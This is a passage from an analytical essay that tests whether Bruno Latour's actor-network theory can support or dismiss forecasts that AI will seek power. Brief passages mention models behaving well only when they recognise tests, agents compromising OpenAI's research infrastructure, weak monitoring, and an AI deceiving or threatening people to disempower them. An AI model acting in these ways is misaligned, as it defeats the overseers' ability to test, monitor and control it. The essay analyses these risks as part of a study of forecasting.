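But some regularities continue whether or not anyone pays to maintain them. On August 2, 2027, the Moon's shadow will cross southern Spain, North Africa and the Arabian Peninsula. Astronomers need money to calculate the shadow's path, but the path does not depend on that money. Latour could reply that they need accurate clocks and agreed coordinates to confirm the prediction to the second. That is true, but a shepherd with no clock will still notice when it gets dark in the middle of the day. Latour is therefore wrong to say that predictions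 never come true where no one has extended a laboratory.

AI forecasts usually combine both kinds of regularity. If scaling laws behave like laws of nature, for example, a model trained with ten times the computing power will make predictably fewer errors, whoever pays for it. But whether anyone builds that model depends on budgets, chips and politics. A forecaster can therefore be confident about how much a larger training run would reduce errors and very unsure whether it will take place. Conversely, a company may have already paid for the chips without knowing what new abilities a lower error rate will bring.

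Scaling laws have held over a wide range, but unlike astronomy, they do not have centuries of successful predictions behind them. Other AI trends have already changed. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that several measures of ability began to rise faster around the time companies released the first reasoning models, in 2024. Anyone who had extended the older trends would have underestimated later progress. Epoch AI adds that the acceleration may not apply to tasks whose answers are hard to check.

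These trends all concern what AI can do. A rising time horizon is evidence for Carlsmith's first step, that people will be able to build very capable planners, but it says little about whether those planners would seek power. To extrapolate behavior, researchers would need a series of measurements of the behavior itself. Even then, a more capable model may be better at recognizing that it is being tested.

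### Who speaks for the machine?

Most evidence about AI comes from AI researchers, and an outside analyst has to decide how far to trust them. *Epistemological Chicken* (1992), by the sociologists Harry Collins and Steven Yearley, raised a general version of this problem for actor-network theory. It discussed Callon's study of scallop fishing and asked how he could know what the scallops had done.

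Collins and Yearley thought that Callon, who was not a marine biologist, could only repeat what the biologists had told him or do amateur biology. They thought sociologists should keep to the question they were trained to answer, which is how scientists come to agree. In their view, a sociologist who also reports on the scallops hands authority back to the scientists she set out to study, even though her approach may sound more radical.

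Callon and Latour replied in the same book with *Don't Throw the Baby Out with the Bath School!* They said their critics were making them choose between nature and society, the two kinds of explanation they had set out to avoid. They denied that writing about scallops meant accepting the scientists' official account, because scientists at work are often still arguing about what a thing can do. An analyst can record the tests each side relies on and see which ones change people's minds.

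The reply works well while a dispute is open, but less well once the analyst says how it ended. In *The Pasteurization of France*, Latour promised to explain the success of Pasteur's followers without using words like "proof" and "efficacy". Yet in his essay on the laboratory, he himself says that the vaccine freed sheep and cows from a terrible death. Collins and Yearley would have pointed out that he got this from Pasteur's team and the government's statisticians.

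Latour gives a better answer elsewhere in the essay. He says he does not know what a microbe is, but anyone can count clear dots on a white dish. Good laboratories turn an obscure process into something an outsider can read. At Pouilly-le-Fort, journalists who knew nothing about bacteria could count the dead sheep.

But the onlookers could not see which vaccine was in the syringe. Geison found that out much later, from notebooks that Pasteur's family had kept private for decades. The onlookers had excellent evidence that the vaccinated sheep survived, but they were wrong about one of the conditions that produced the result. Someone who tried to repeat the trial with the oxygen vaccine would have run a different experiment.

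An analyst of AI is in some ways better off than Callon was with the scallops, because she can use many of the models herself and repeat published tests to check the results. But she can't use models that a company has not released, or repeat tests whose details it keeps secret. The Rundown AI notes that when METR assessed how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the company redacted much of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

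A researcher using actor-network theory can ask useful questions about a test without knowing how to train a model. When a company reports a success rate, she can ask who chose the tasks, who decided what counted as success, and whether anyone gave the same tasks to an older model. If the company uses the result to support a claim about its next model, she can ask which conditions will change. Deciding whether those changes matter takes technical knowledge. If she relies on AI researchers for that judgment, she should name them and give their reasons, so that readers do not mistake it for something she learned by following the actors.

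It also helps to record why experts agree. An analyst who recorded only that Anthropic and METR both judged the risk from the July models to be low might assume the same of the next model, even though METR's reasoning gives her grounds for checking again. She should also allow for evidence she cannot see. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of its public report, Jurkovic and colleagues thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

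## Does the theory justify dismissing forecasts of dangerous AI?

Latour was impatient with the idea that machines might escape their makers. Tommaso Venturini, a sociologist who worked with him, uses actor-network theory to argue that such an escape is improbable. Both make claims about what future AI will not do, and those claims need support just as Carlsmith's prediction does.

### The earth-moving machine

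According to Venturini, Latour devoted only one text to AI, *A dialog with Richard Powers in Honor of HAL* (Latour and Powers, 1997). In it, Latour and the American novelist Richard Powers exchange e-mails over several months about the test that Alan Turing proposed in 1950. In the test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, and the machine passes if the judge cannot reliably tell them apart.

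Powers thought a machine that passed would cast doubt on human minds too. If a mindless program could hold a convincing conversation, he wondered, how could he be sure that his own consciousness was not a similar kind of cheating?

Latour answered by proposing a Turing test for shoveling. Anyone can tell an earth-moving machine from a laborer with a spade, because the machine moves tons while the laborer moves kilos. People build machines to be more powerful than themselves, so he found it bizarre to imagine the two as equals. He thought the same of intelligence and emotion, citing Hollywood as a powerful machine for producing tears. He asked why anyone would conclude from this inequality that machines are escaping us.

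The answer may depend on what the machine is better at. An excavator is much stronger than its driver but no better at deciding where to dig. Carlsmith's planners would outperform people at strategy, persuasion and hacking, which are among the skills people would need to control them. So the excavator is a poor guide to the machines that worry Carlsmith.

Latour also objected that Turing's test isolates the two contestants, when people think with the help of notebooks, colleagues and libraries, and a computer depends on the work of many engineers. He made a similar point to the newspaper *Libération* in 1997, after IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov. In his view, the match set one form of *Homo sapiens* against another, since Deep Blue contained centuries of recorded games and a vast amount of programmers' work.

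This is a good criticism of the test. An evaluator who studies a model on its own will miss what it could do with a search engine, a bank account or a cooperative employee. But the criticism is hardly reassuring, because these connections would usually make the model more capable. All the human work in Deep Blue didn't make its play predictable either, since programmers who could foresee its every move could have beaten Kasparov themselves.

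### Does anything break free?

Venturini extends the objection from Turing's test to the *singularity*, by which he means the moment when AI breaks free of its human creators. He argues that "nothing ever breaks free from anything" and lists the people AI systems depend on, including mathematicians, engineers, investors, the writers of the text that models learn from, and the low-paid workers who label data. Companies also hired people to rate the models' answers after early systems picked up racism and hate speech from the web.

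Part of Venturini's evidence is out of date. In 1997 and in 2023, chess programs could improve by playing each other because the rules determine who has won. Venturini argued that chatbots could not improve in the same way, because nobody can define an interesting text as clearly as a win in chess. Companies have since trained models heavily on mathematics and programming problems whose answers a computer can check, and they use some models to rate the answers of others. People still design this training, but they do less of the judging than he expected.

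His conclusion also has two possible meanings. The first is that nothing exists without support from other things. This is true of chatbots, but also of people, whom Venturini describes as intelligent machines that are not self-sufficient. People need food, water and one another, and they can still be extremely dangerous.

Alternatively, it could mean that nothing people make ever escapes their control. That would be reassuring, but there are counterexamples. In 1988 a graduate student, Robert Morris, released a program that copied itself between computers on the early internet. Although the program depended entirely on machines that other people owned, powered and maintained, it spread much faster than he had intended and disabled thousands of computers.

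The case shows that a program can depend on people and be out of their control at the same time. It is weak evidence that people could lose control of AI permanently, because administrators removed the program within days.

### Dependence and control

Suppose an AI system runs in a data center that needs electricity from a power company. The company can cut off the supply, but this gives people control only if someone notices that the system is misbehaving. If copies are running elsewhere, other companies have to act too. People also have to be able to manage without the system, which may be difficult if hospitals and banks rely on it.

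The last condition is a particular problem for Venturini. To show that machines need people, he describes the history of technology as one of growing interdependence. That history is also evidence that people increasingly depend on machines, and the more they depend on a machine, the more they will lose by switching it off.

OpenAI's shutdown of a training service in July 2026 supports both sides. The company was able to act, but only after agents had compromised its research infrastructure.

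Latour's own account of power is not reassuring either. In his account, a prince is only as strong as his allies, so an AI system with many human helpers is more powerful than an isolated one. Venturini similarly observes that today's AI can do more than its "less plugged-in predecessors". The helpers could desert the system, but many princes have stayed in power for decades because no soldier wanted to be the first to leave.

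Dependence matters more for some of Carlsmith's steps than for others. His fourth step requires more than a trillion dollars of damage, and something that depends on others can cause that much. A virus cannot reproduce without its host's cells, yet the coronavirus that emerged in 2019 cost the world economy trillions.

The fifth step, the permanent disempowerment of nearly everyone, is harder. A system that needed people to run power stations and make chips would have to keep them working or replace them. It might pay, deceive or threaten them, as human rulers have done, but each of these methods could fail. The argument from dependence is therefore a reason to lower the probability of the fifth step somewhat, though by less if machines could do the work well themselves.

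### A forecast of safety

The claim that AI will not break free is also a forecast. It concerns machines that have left no traces, so if Latour's rule about traces excludes Carlsmith's prediction, it excludes this one too. Someone who relaxes the rule and reasons from past machines has to explain why past machines are a good guide to systems that plan strategically. Machines have never permanently disempowered humanity, but this is weak evidence that future ones won't, because earlier machines could not have done it.

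Venturini also says that the dynamics of science and technology are "always bound to defy our expectations". This claim is in tension with his confidence about the singularity.

Venturini made a more successful forecast about advertising. He expected people to share AI-generated content in the hope that recommendation algorithms would promote it, because the companies financing AI also dominated the online attention economy. In September 2025 Meta launched Vibes, a feed of short AI-generated videos. He got this right by tracing who paid for AI and adding a premise about what they wanted. The same reasoning did not lead him to predict AI agents that write software, whose success depends more on working code than on clicks.

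A defender of Venturini could say that he is mainly telling us where to look for danger. If an AI system disempowered people, it would have help from the company that deployed it, the officials who allowed the deployment and the customers who relied on it. Someone who fears a rogue machine may think only of how to unplug it, but someone who studies the whole industry can also use laws, economic incentives and political campaigns. These could also work against Carlsmith's scenario, since his second step is about incentives to build and deploy AI systems.

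Bareis, Ackerl and Heil's (2026) review of academic papers on existential risk supports this defense. Almost none of the 81 papers discussed the chips, data centers, investment or politics that AI depends on. The exceptions included a paper by Thorstad on physical limits to AI's growth and one that compared uncontrollable AI to corporations pursuing profit. A forecaster who describes AI as a lone agent leaves out much of what would have to happen for it to gain power.

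But Bareis and colleagues also conclude that these futures are better described as "wishful worries" than as plausible trajectories that policymakers must prioritize. Their evidence does not establish this, because they searched two databases of academic journals and much AI forecasting appears elsewhere. *AI 2027*, for example, came with a separate forecast of computing power. A danger could also be real even if every published argument for it were poor.

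The defense therefore gives forecasters good advice about what to include, but it does not justify calling the danger improbable.

### From "if" to "then"

A more cautious follower of Latour could decline to make any forecast, whether of danger or of safety. The philosopher Alfred Nordmann made a well-known case for this kind of restraint in *If and Then* (2007), which criticized ethicists who debated nanotechnology and human enhancement as if the technologies were about to arrive.

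Nordmann noticed that people in such discussions often introduce a remote possibility with "if", then demand action as though the condition had already been met. For example, someone might reasonably say that if people could ever stop aging, they would have to ask whether withholding the treatment was like murder. Without the condition, this becomes the claim that anyone who doubts the research will succeed is already complicit in murder.

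He found a similar slide in the draft minutes of a workshop on devices that let paralyzed people spell out words using brain signals. The devices had gone from 2 bits a minute in 2002 to 40 about four years later. According to the minutes, they might match natural speech by 2020 if progress continued at a similar rate.

The phrase "a similar rate" leaves a large uncertainty. Nordmann counts eight bits to a letter, so speech at 150 five-letter words a minute would need about 6,000 bits a minute. The devices would reach that speed around 2013 if their speed multiplied by 20 every four years, but would take more than 600 years if it rose by 38 bits a minute every four years.

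In 2023, two American teams reported implants that let paralyzed women communicate at 62 and 78 words a minute, roughly half the speed of normal conversation. The date the workshop predicted was too early, but the possibility deserved attention. These implants decode attempts to speak and do not read thoughts in general, a distinction Nordmann was right to insist on.

Nordmann's warning applies to some writing about AI. Carlsmith makes his "ifs" explicit by giving each step a conditional probability, but a reader may remember only the dramatic ending and forget the conditions. Journalists and politicians can also leave out the conditions when they repeat a forecast, which may then affect decisions more than its evidence warrants.

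Nordmann was less fair to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Bostrom had written in 2006 that anyone who imagined 2050 without human-level AI was making a big assumption, and that people should therefore also consider a 2050 with it. Nordmann accused him of inferring from a lack of certainty that the two outcomes were equally likely. But a possibility can be worth considering even if it is less likely than the alternative. By 2026, several of the world's largest companies were trying to build human-level AI.

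### Is concern a scarce resource?

Nordmann's other main argument is that ethical concern is scarce and that people waste it on incredible futures. He wanted ethicists to look at technologies such as deep brain stimulation, which was already changing patients' movements and moods. People who study AI's present harms often make the same complaint about existential risk.

Attention is limited, but one topic does not always displace another. In a 2025 study, the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi ran survey experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Reading about existential risks from AI made people more worried about those risks without making them less worried about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. This is evidence about public opinion, but parliamentary time and research budgets may be harder to share between the two.

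When people do have to choose which harm to work on, they should consider how large each harm would be as well as how likely it is. Suppose a regulator has one spare team. It could work on chatbot fraud that costs $1 billion a year and prevent a tenth of it, saving $100 million. Or it could reduce the chance of a $1 trillion accident from 1% to 0.9%. The expected saving would be $1 billion, even though the accident will probably never happen.

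If the chance of the accident were only 0.01%, and the team again reduced it by a tenth, the expected saving would be $10 million, and the regulator should choose fraud. Nordmann is right that a mere possibility is not enough. But the regulator needs an estimate to know which to choose, and she could not make one under a policy of silence.

Armin Grunwald, a philosopher who works on technology assessment, has proposed a compromise: speculation has a place in thinking about future technologies, provided that people make clear what kind of knowledge it rests on. He would call this exploratory philosophy, not applied ethics. The requirement is sensible, and a forecaster could meet it by marking each claim as measured, extrapolated or assumed. Whether the work is called philosophy or ethics matters less, because a company must still decide whether to train a model even if most of the relevant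 knowledge is speculative.

Nordmann also leaves room for reasonable extrapolation, which he suggests people can recognize by checking whether somebody is currently funding research based on the scenario. In 2007 this test could rule out many scenarios. Applied to AI in 2026, it would admit OpenAI's automated researcher and Anthropic's next model. It would also admit much of Carlsmith's argument, since companies are paying for planning and scientific ability, though not for systems that seek power over people.

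### Waiting for the ozone hole

Saying nothing about a technology until its effects are known can also do harm if the technology has become hard to change by then. David Collingridge described this dilemma in 1980. People can change a technology easily while it is new, but they do not yet know what it will do. By the time they know, industries and habits have grown up around it.

Latour's *We Have Never Been Modern* (1993) opens with a newspaper report about the hole in the ozone layer. Chemists and meteorologists disagree about the cause, while companies and heads of state hesitate. Latour asks, "Should we wait? Is it already too late?"

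The history of the ozone hole is a problem for anyone who would wait for a danger to leave traces before taking it seriously. In 1974, before anyone had observed damage to the ozone layer, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland predicted that chlorofluorocarbons, gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, would cause it. They reasoned from laboratory measurements of how chlorine reacts with ozone, and from the fact that nothing in the lower atmosphere destroys the gases. The United States banned most uses in spray cans in 1978, and British scientists reported the Antarctic hole in 1985.

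Molina and Rowland got important details wrong, since they expected a gradual loss of ozone and did not foresee a hole over Antarctica. But they were right about the danger, and the governments that acted early on their warning made the right decision.

Their case was stronger than Carlsmith's because the gases already existed, people were releasing them in known quantities, and chemists could measure the reactions. The example shows only that a forecast can deserve action before the harm has left any trace, if other good evidence supports it.

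### Candidates for a common world

Latour's political philosophy leaves more room for such warnings than his rule about traces does. In *Politics of Nature*, published in French in 1999, he asked how a society should decide which people and things to include. He proposed separating two powers, which he pictured as houses of a parliament. The power to take into account is for finding whatever the society is leaving out, and the power to arrange in rank order is for deciding what place each newcomer should have.

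Heaney's review of Harman's *Bruno Latour* explains why the order matters. On Harman's reading, Latour built his politics on ignorance of future relations, because things that come together in new ways surprise people. The society can therefore never close its list, since something it has excluded may return and force it to think again.

Mad cow disease, one of Latour's examples, shows why a warning may deserve consideration before anyone has proved it. British scientists identified the disease in cattle in 1986. In February 1989, a government committee thought it most unlikely that the disease would affect people, but said the consequences would be extremely serious if it was wrong about this. Later that year, the government banned cattle brains and spinal cords from human food. In 1996, it announced that ten people had probably caught a fatal brain disease from infected cattle.

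The ban came more than six years before that announcement and almost certainly saved lives. Later forecasts of the death toll ranged from about a hundred to more than a hundred thousand, and 178 people in Britain have died. People were right to take the danger into account, but doing so did not show how large it was.

It is less clear whether an unbuilt machine can be a candidate. In *Outline of a Parliament of Things*, Latour (2018) says that such a parliament "merely" takes into account what already exists among us. A model that nobody has trained does not qualify, but existing models do, along with their failures, the laboratories' plans and the researchers who worry about what comes next. A warning about future AI could enter the parliament through any of these.

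Venturini could use the same procedure to argue that advertising is a more urgent problem than a loss of control, and the other side could answer with evidence. He could not properly use it to keep the warning about a loss of control from being heard. The procedure would not settle their disagreement, because ranking the dangers requires evidence about the machines.

### Deciding without a final decision

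In *Acting in an Uncertain World*, Callon, Lascoumes and Barthe (2009) argue that people facing uncertainty should decide step by step and keep the ability to change course, which they call measured action. They treat precaution as a form of action, in which people investigate a suspected danger while limiting their exposure to it.

French policy on nuclear waste is a good example. In 1991, after local protests stopped work on underground storage sites, Parliament ordered fifteen years of research into three options: separating and transforming the most dangerous materials, burying the waste, and storing it near the surface. In 2006 it chose deep burial as the main solution but required that the decision remain reversible for at least a century.

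For AI, measured action would mean training and releasing models in stages, with tests between stages and an agreement about which results would stop the work. Anthropic's 14-day wait before using a new model for research is a small step of this kind. The approach does not require anyone to know in advance whether Carlsmith is right.

Measured action requires warnings to arrive while there is still time to act on them. A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, but not one whose weights thousands of people have downloaded. If a model behaved well in tests because it recognized them, every stage might go smoothly until the last. Anyone using measured action still has to estimate how likely this is to decide how large each stage should be.

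The precautionary principle leaves a similar gap. Under the version that governments adopted at Rio de Janeiro in 1992, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. So an official cannot reject a warning about AI merely because it is unproven. But she still has to decide whether the threat is credible, and delaying AI development could also do harm, for example by slowing medical research.

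Callon and colleagues would involve the public through *hybrid forums*, in which experts, politicians and ordinary citizens discuss a controversy. *Acting in an Uncertain World* applies the idea to disputes over asbestos, gene therapy, genetically modified crops and cell phone towers, among others. Non-experts can contribute facts as well as opinions. Residents may notice an unusual number of illnesses before any scientist does, and people who use AI at work may notice failures that its developers missed.

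Sheila Jasanoff, in *Review of Acting in an Uncertain World*, asks what such procedures are for, and whether consensus is an end in itself. With AI, the answer depends on what is being decided. Citizens are entitled to decide how much risk they will accept and who should bear it, but they cannot establish by agreement whether a model would deceive its developers. A forum that reached consensus on that could be dangerously wrong.

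### Why did Latour trust climate forecasts?

Latour spent much of his later career writing about climate change, and he took projections of future warming seriously. By 2004 he was alarmed that people were using arguments like his to cast doubt on global warming. In *Why Has Critique Run out of Steam?*, he compared scholars to generals who are always ready for the previous war, and worried about leaving students unprepared for threats nobody had anticipated.

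In *The Bruno Latour paradox*, the historian Fressoz (2023) thinks that Latour abandoned his method when he turned to ecology. Fressoz complains that *Politics of Nature* hardly mentions production, companies, machines or lobbies, which the younger Latour would have described in detail. Maniglier (2023) is more sympathetic and presents climate change as the clearest symbol of a planetary event that Latour's philosophy helps people understand. If Fressoz is right, Latour's trust in climate science does not show that actor-network theory can support a forecast. His trust still shows that the theory's best-known advocate felt free to talk about the future.

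Climate projections include claims about conditions that have not yet occurred. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change estimates that doubling the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere would eventually warm the planet by about 3°C, with a likely range of 2.5 to 4°C. The concentration has risen by only about half since the eighteenth century, so the estimate describes how the climate is disposed to respond to a doubling.

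Nordmann used global warming as an example of responsible forecasting. People had first satisfied themselves that the trend was real, and the projections did not assume new capabilities or scientific breakthroughs. Some AI forecasts meet this standard better than others.

| | Climate projections | Forecasts of what AI can do | Forecasts that AI will seek power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed trend | About 1.4°C of warming since the late nineteenth century | Higher test scores and longer tasks | Some incidents and experiments, but no agreed measure |
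| Mechanism | Greenhouse gases absorb heat, as John Tyndall measured in 1859 | Larger training runs reduce errors, but nobody can say exactly which abilities will follow | Power is useful for many goals, but how strongly this would affect a real system is in dispute |
| Past forecasts | Mostly accurate since the 1970s | Often too cautious in recent years | Very few that anyone can check yet |

Climate science has a strong record of past forecasts. In 2020 Zeke Hausfather and colleagues examined 17 projections of global temperature published between 1970 and 2007. Ten were consistent with later observations, and 14 were once the researchers allowed for differences between expected and actual emissions. They could make this correction because climate scientists project emissions separately from the planet's response to them.

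AI forecasters can make the same separation by stating what a system would do if a company built it and, separately, how likely the company is to build it. Carlsmith's steps already partly do this. But the laws of physics will be the same in 2050, whereas developers keep changing how they build and train AI.

Some climate warnings also have much weaker evidence. A large system of Atlantic currents carries heat northward, and scientists worry that warming could make it collapse. Models disagree about how close a collapse is. Researchers have evidence that the currents changed abruptly in the distant past, while AI forecasters have no equivalent evidence. Still, governments do not ignore the possibility of a collapse merely because nobody has directly measured one.

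Fressoz thinks that describing scientists' work is the best way to give them the trust they deserve. A researcher who did this for climate scientists would find thermometers and satellites, several independent groups building models, and half a century of forecasts to check. For people who predict power-seeking AI, she would find philosophical arguments, a growing number of experiments, and companies that keep some of their evidence secret. This is a good reason to be much less certain about AI than about the climate, and to distrust very low estimates of the danger as much as very high ones.
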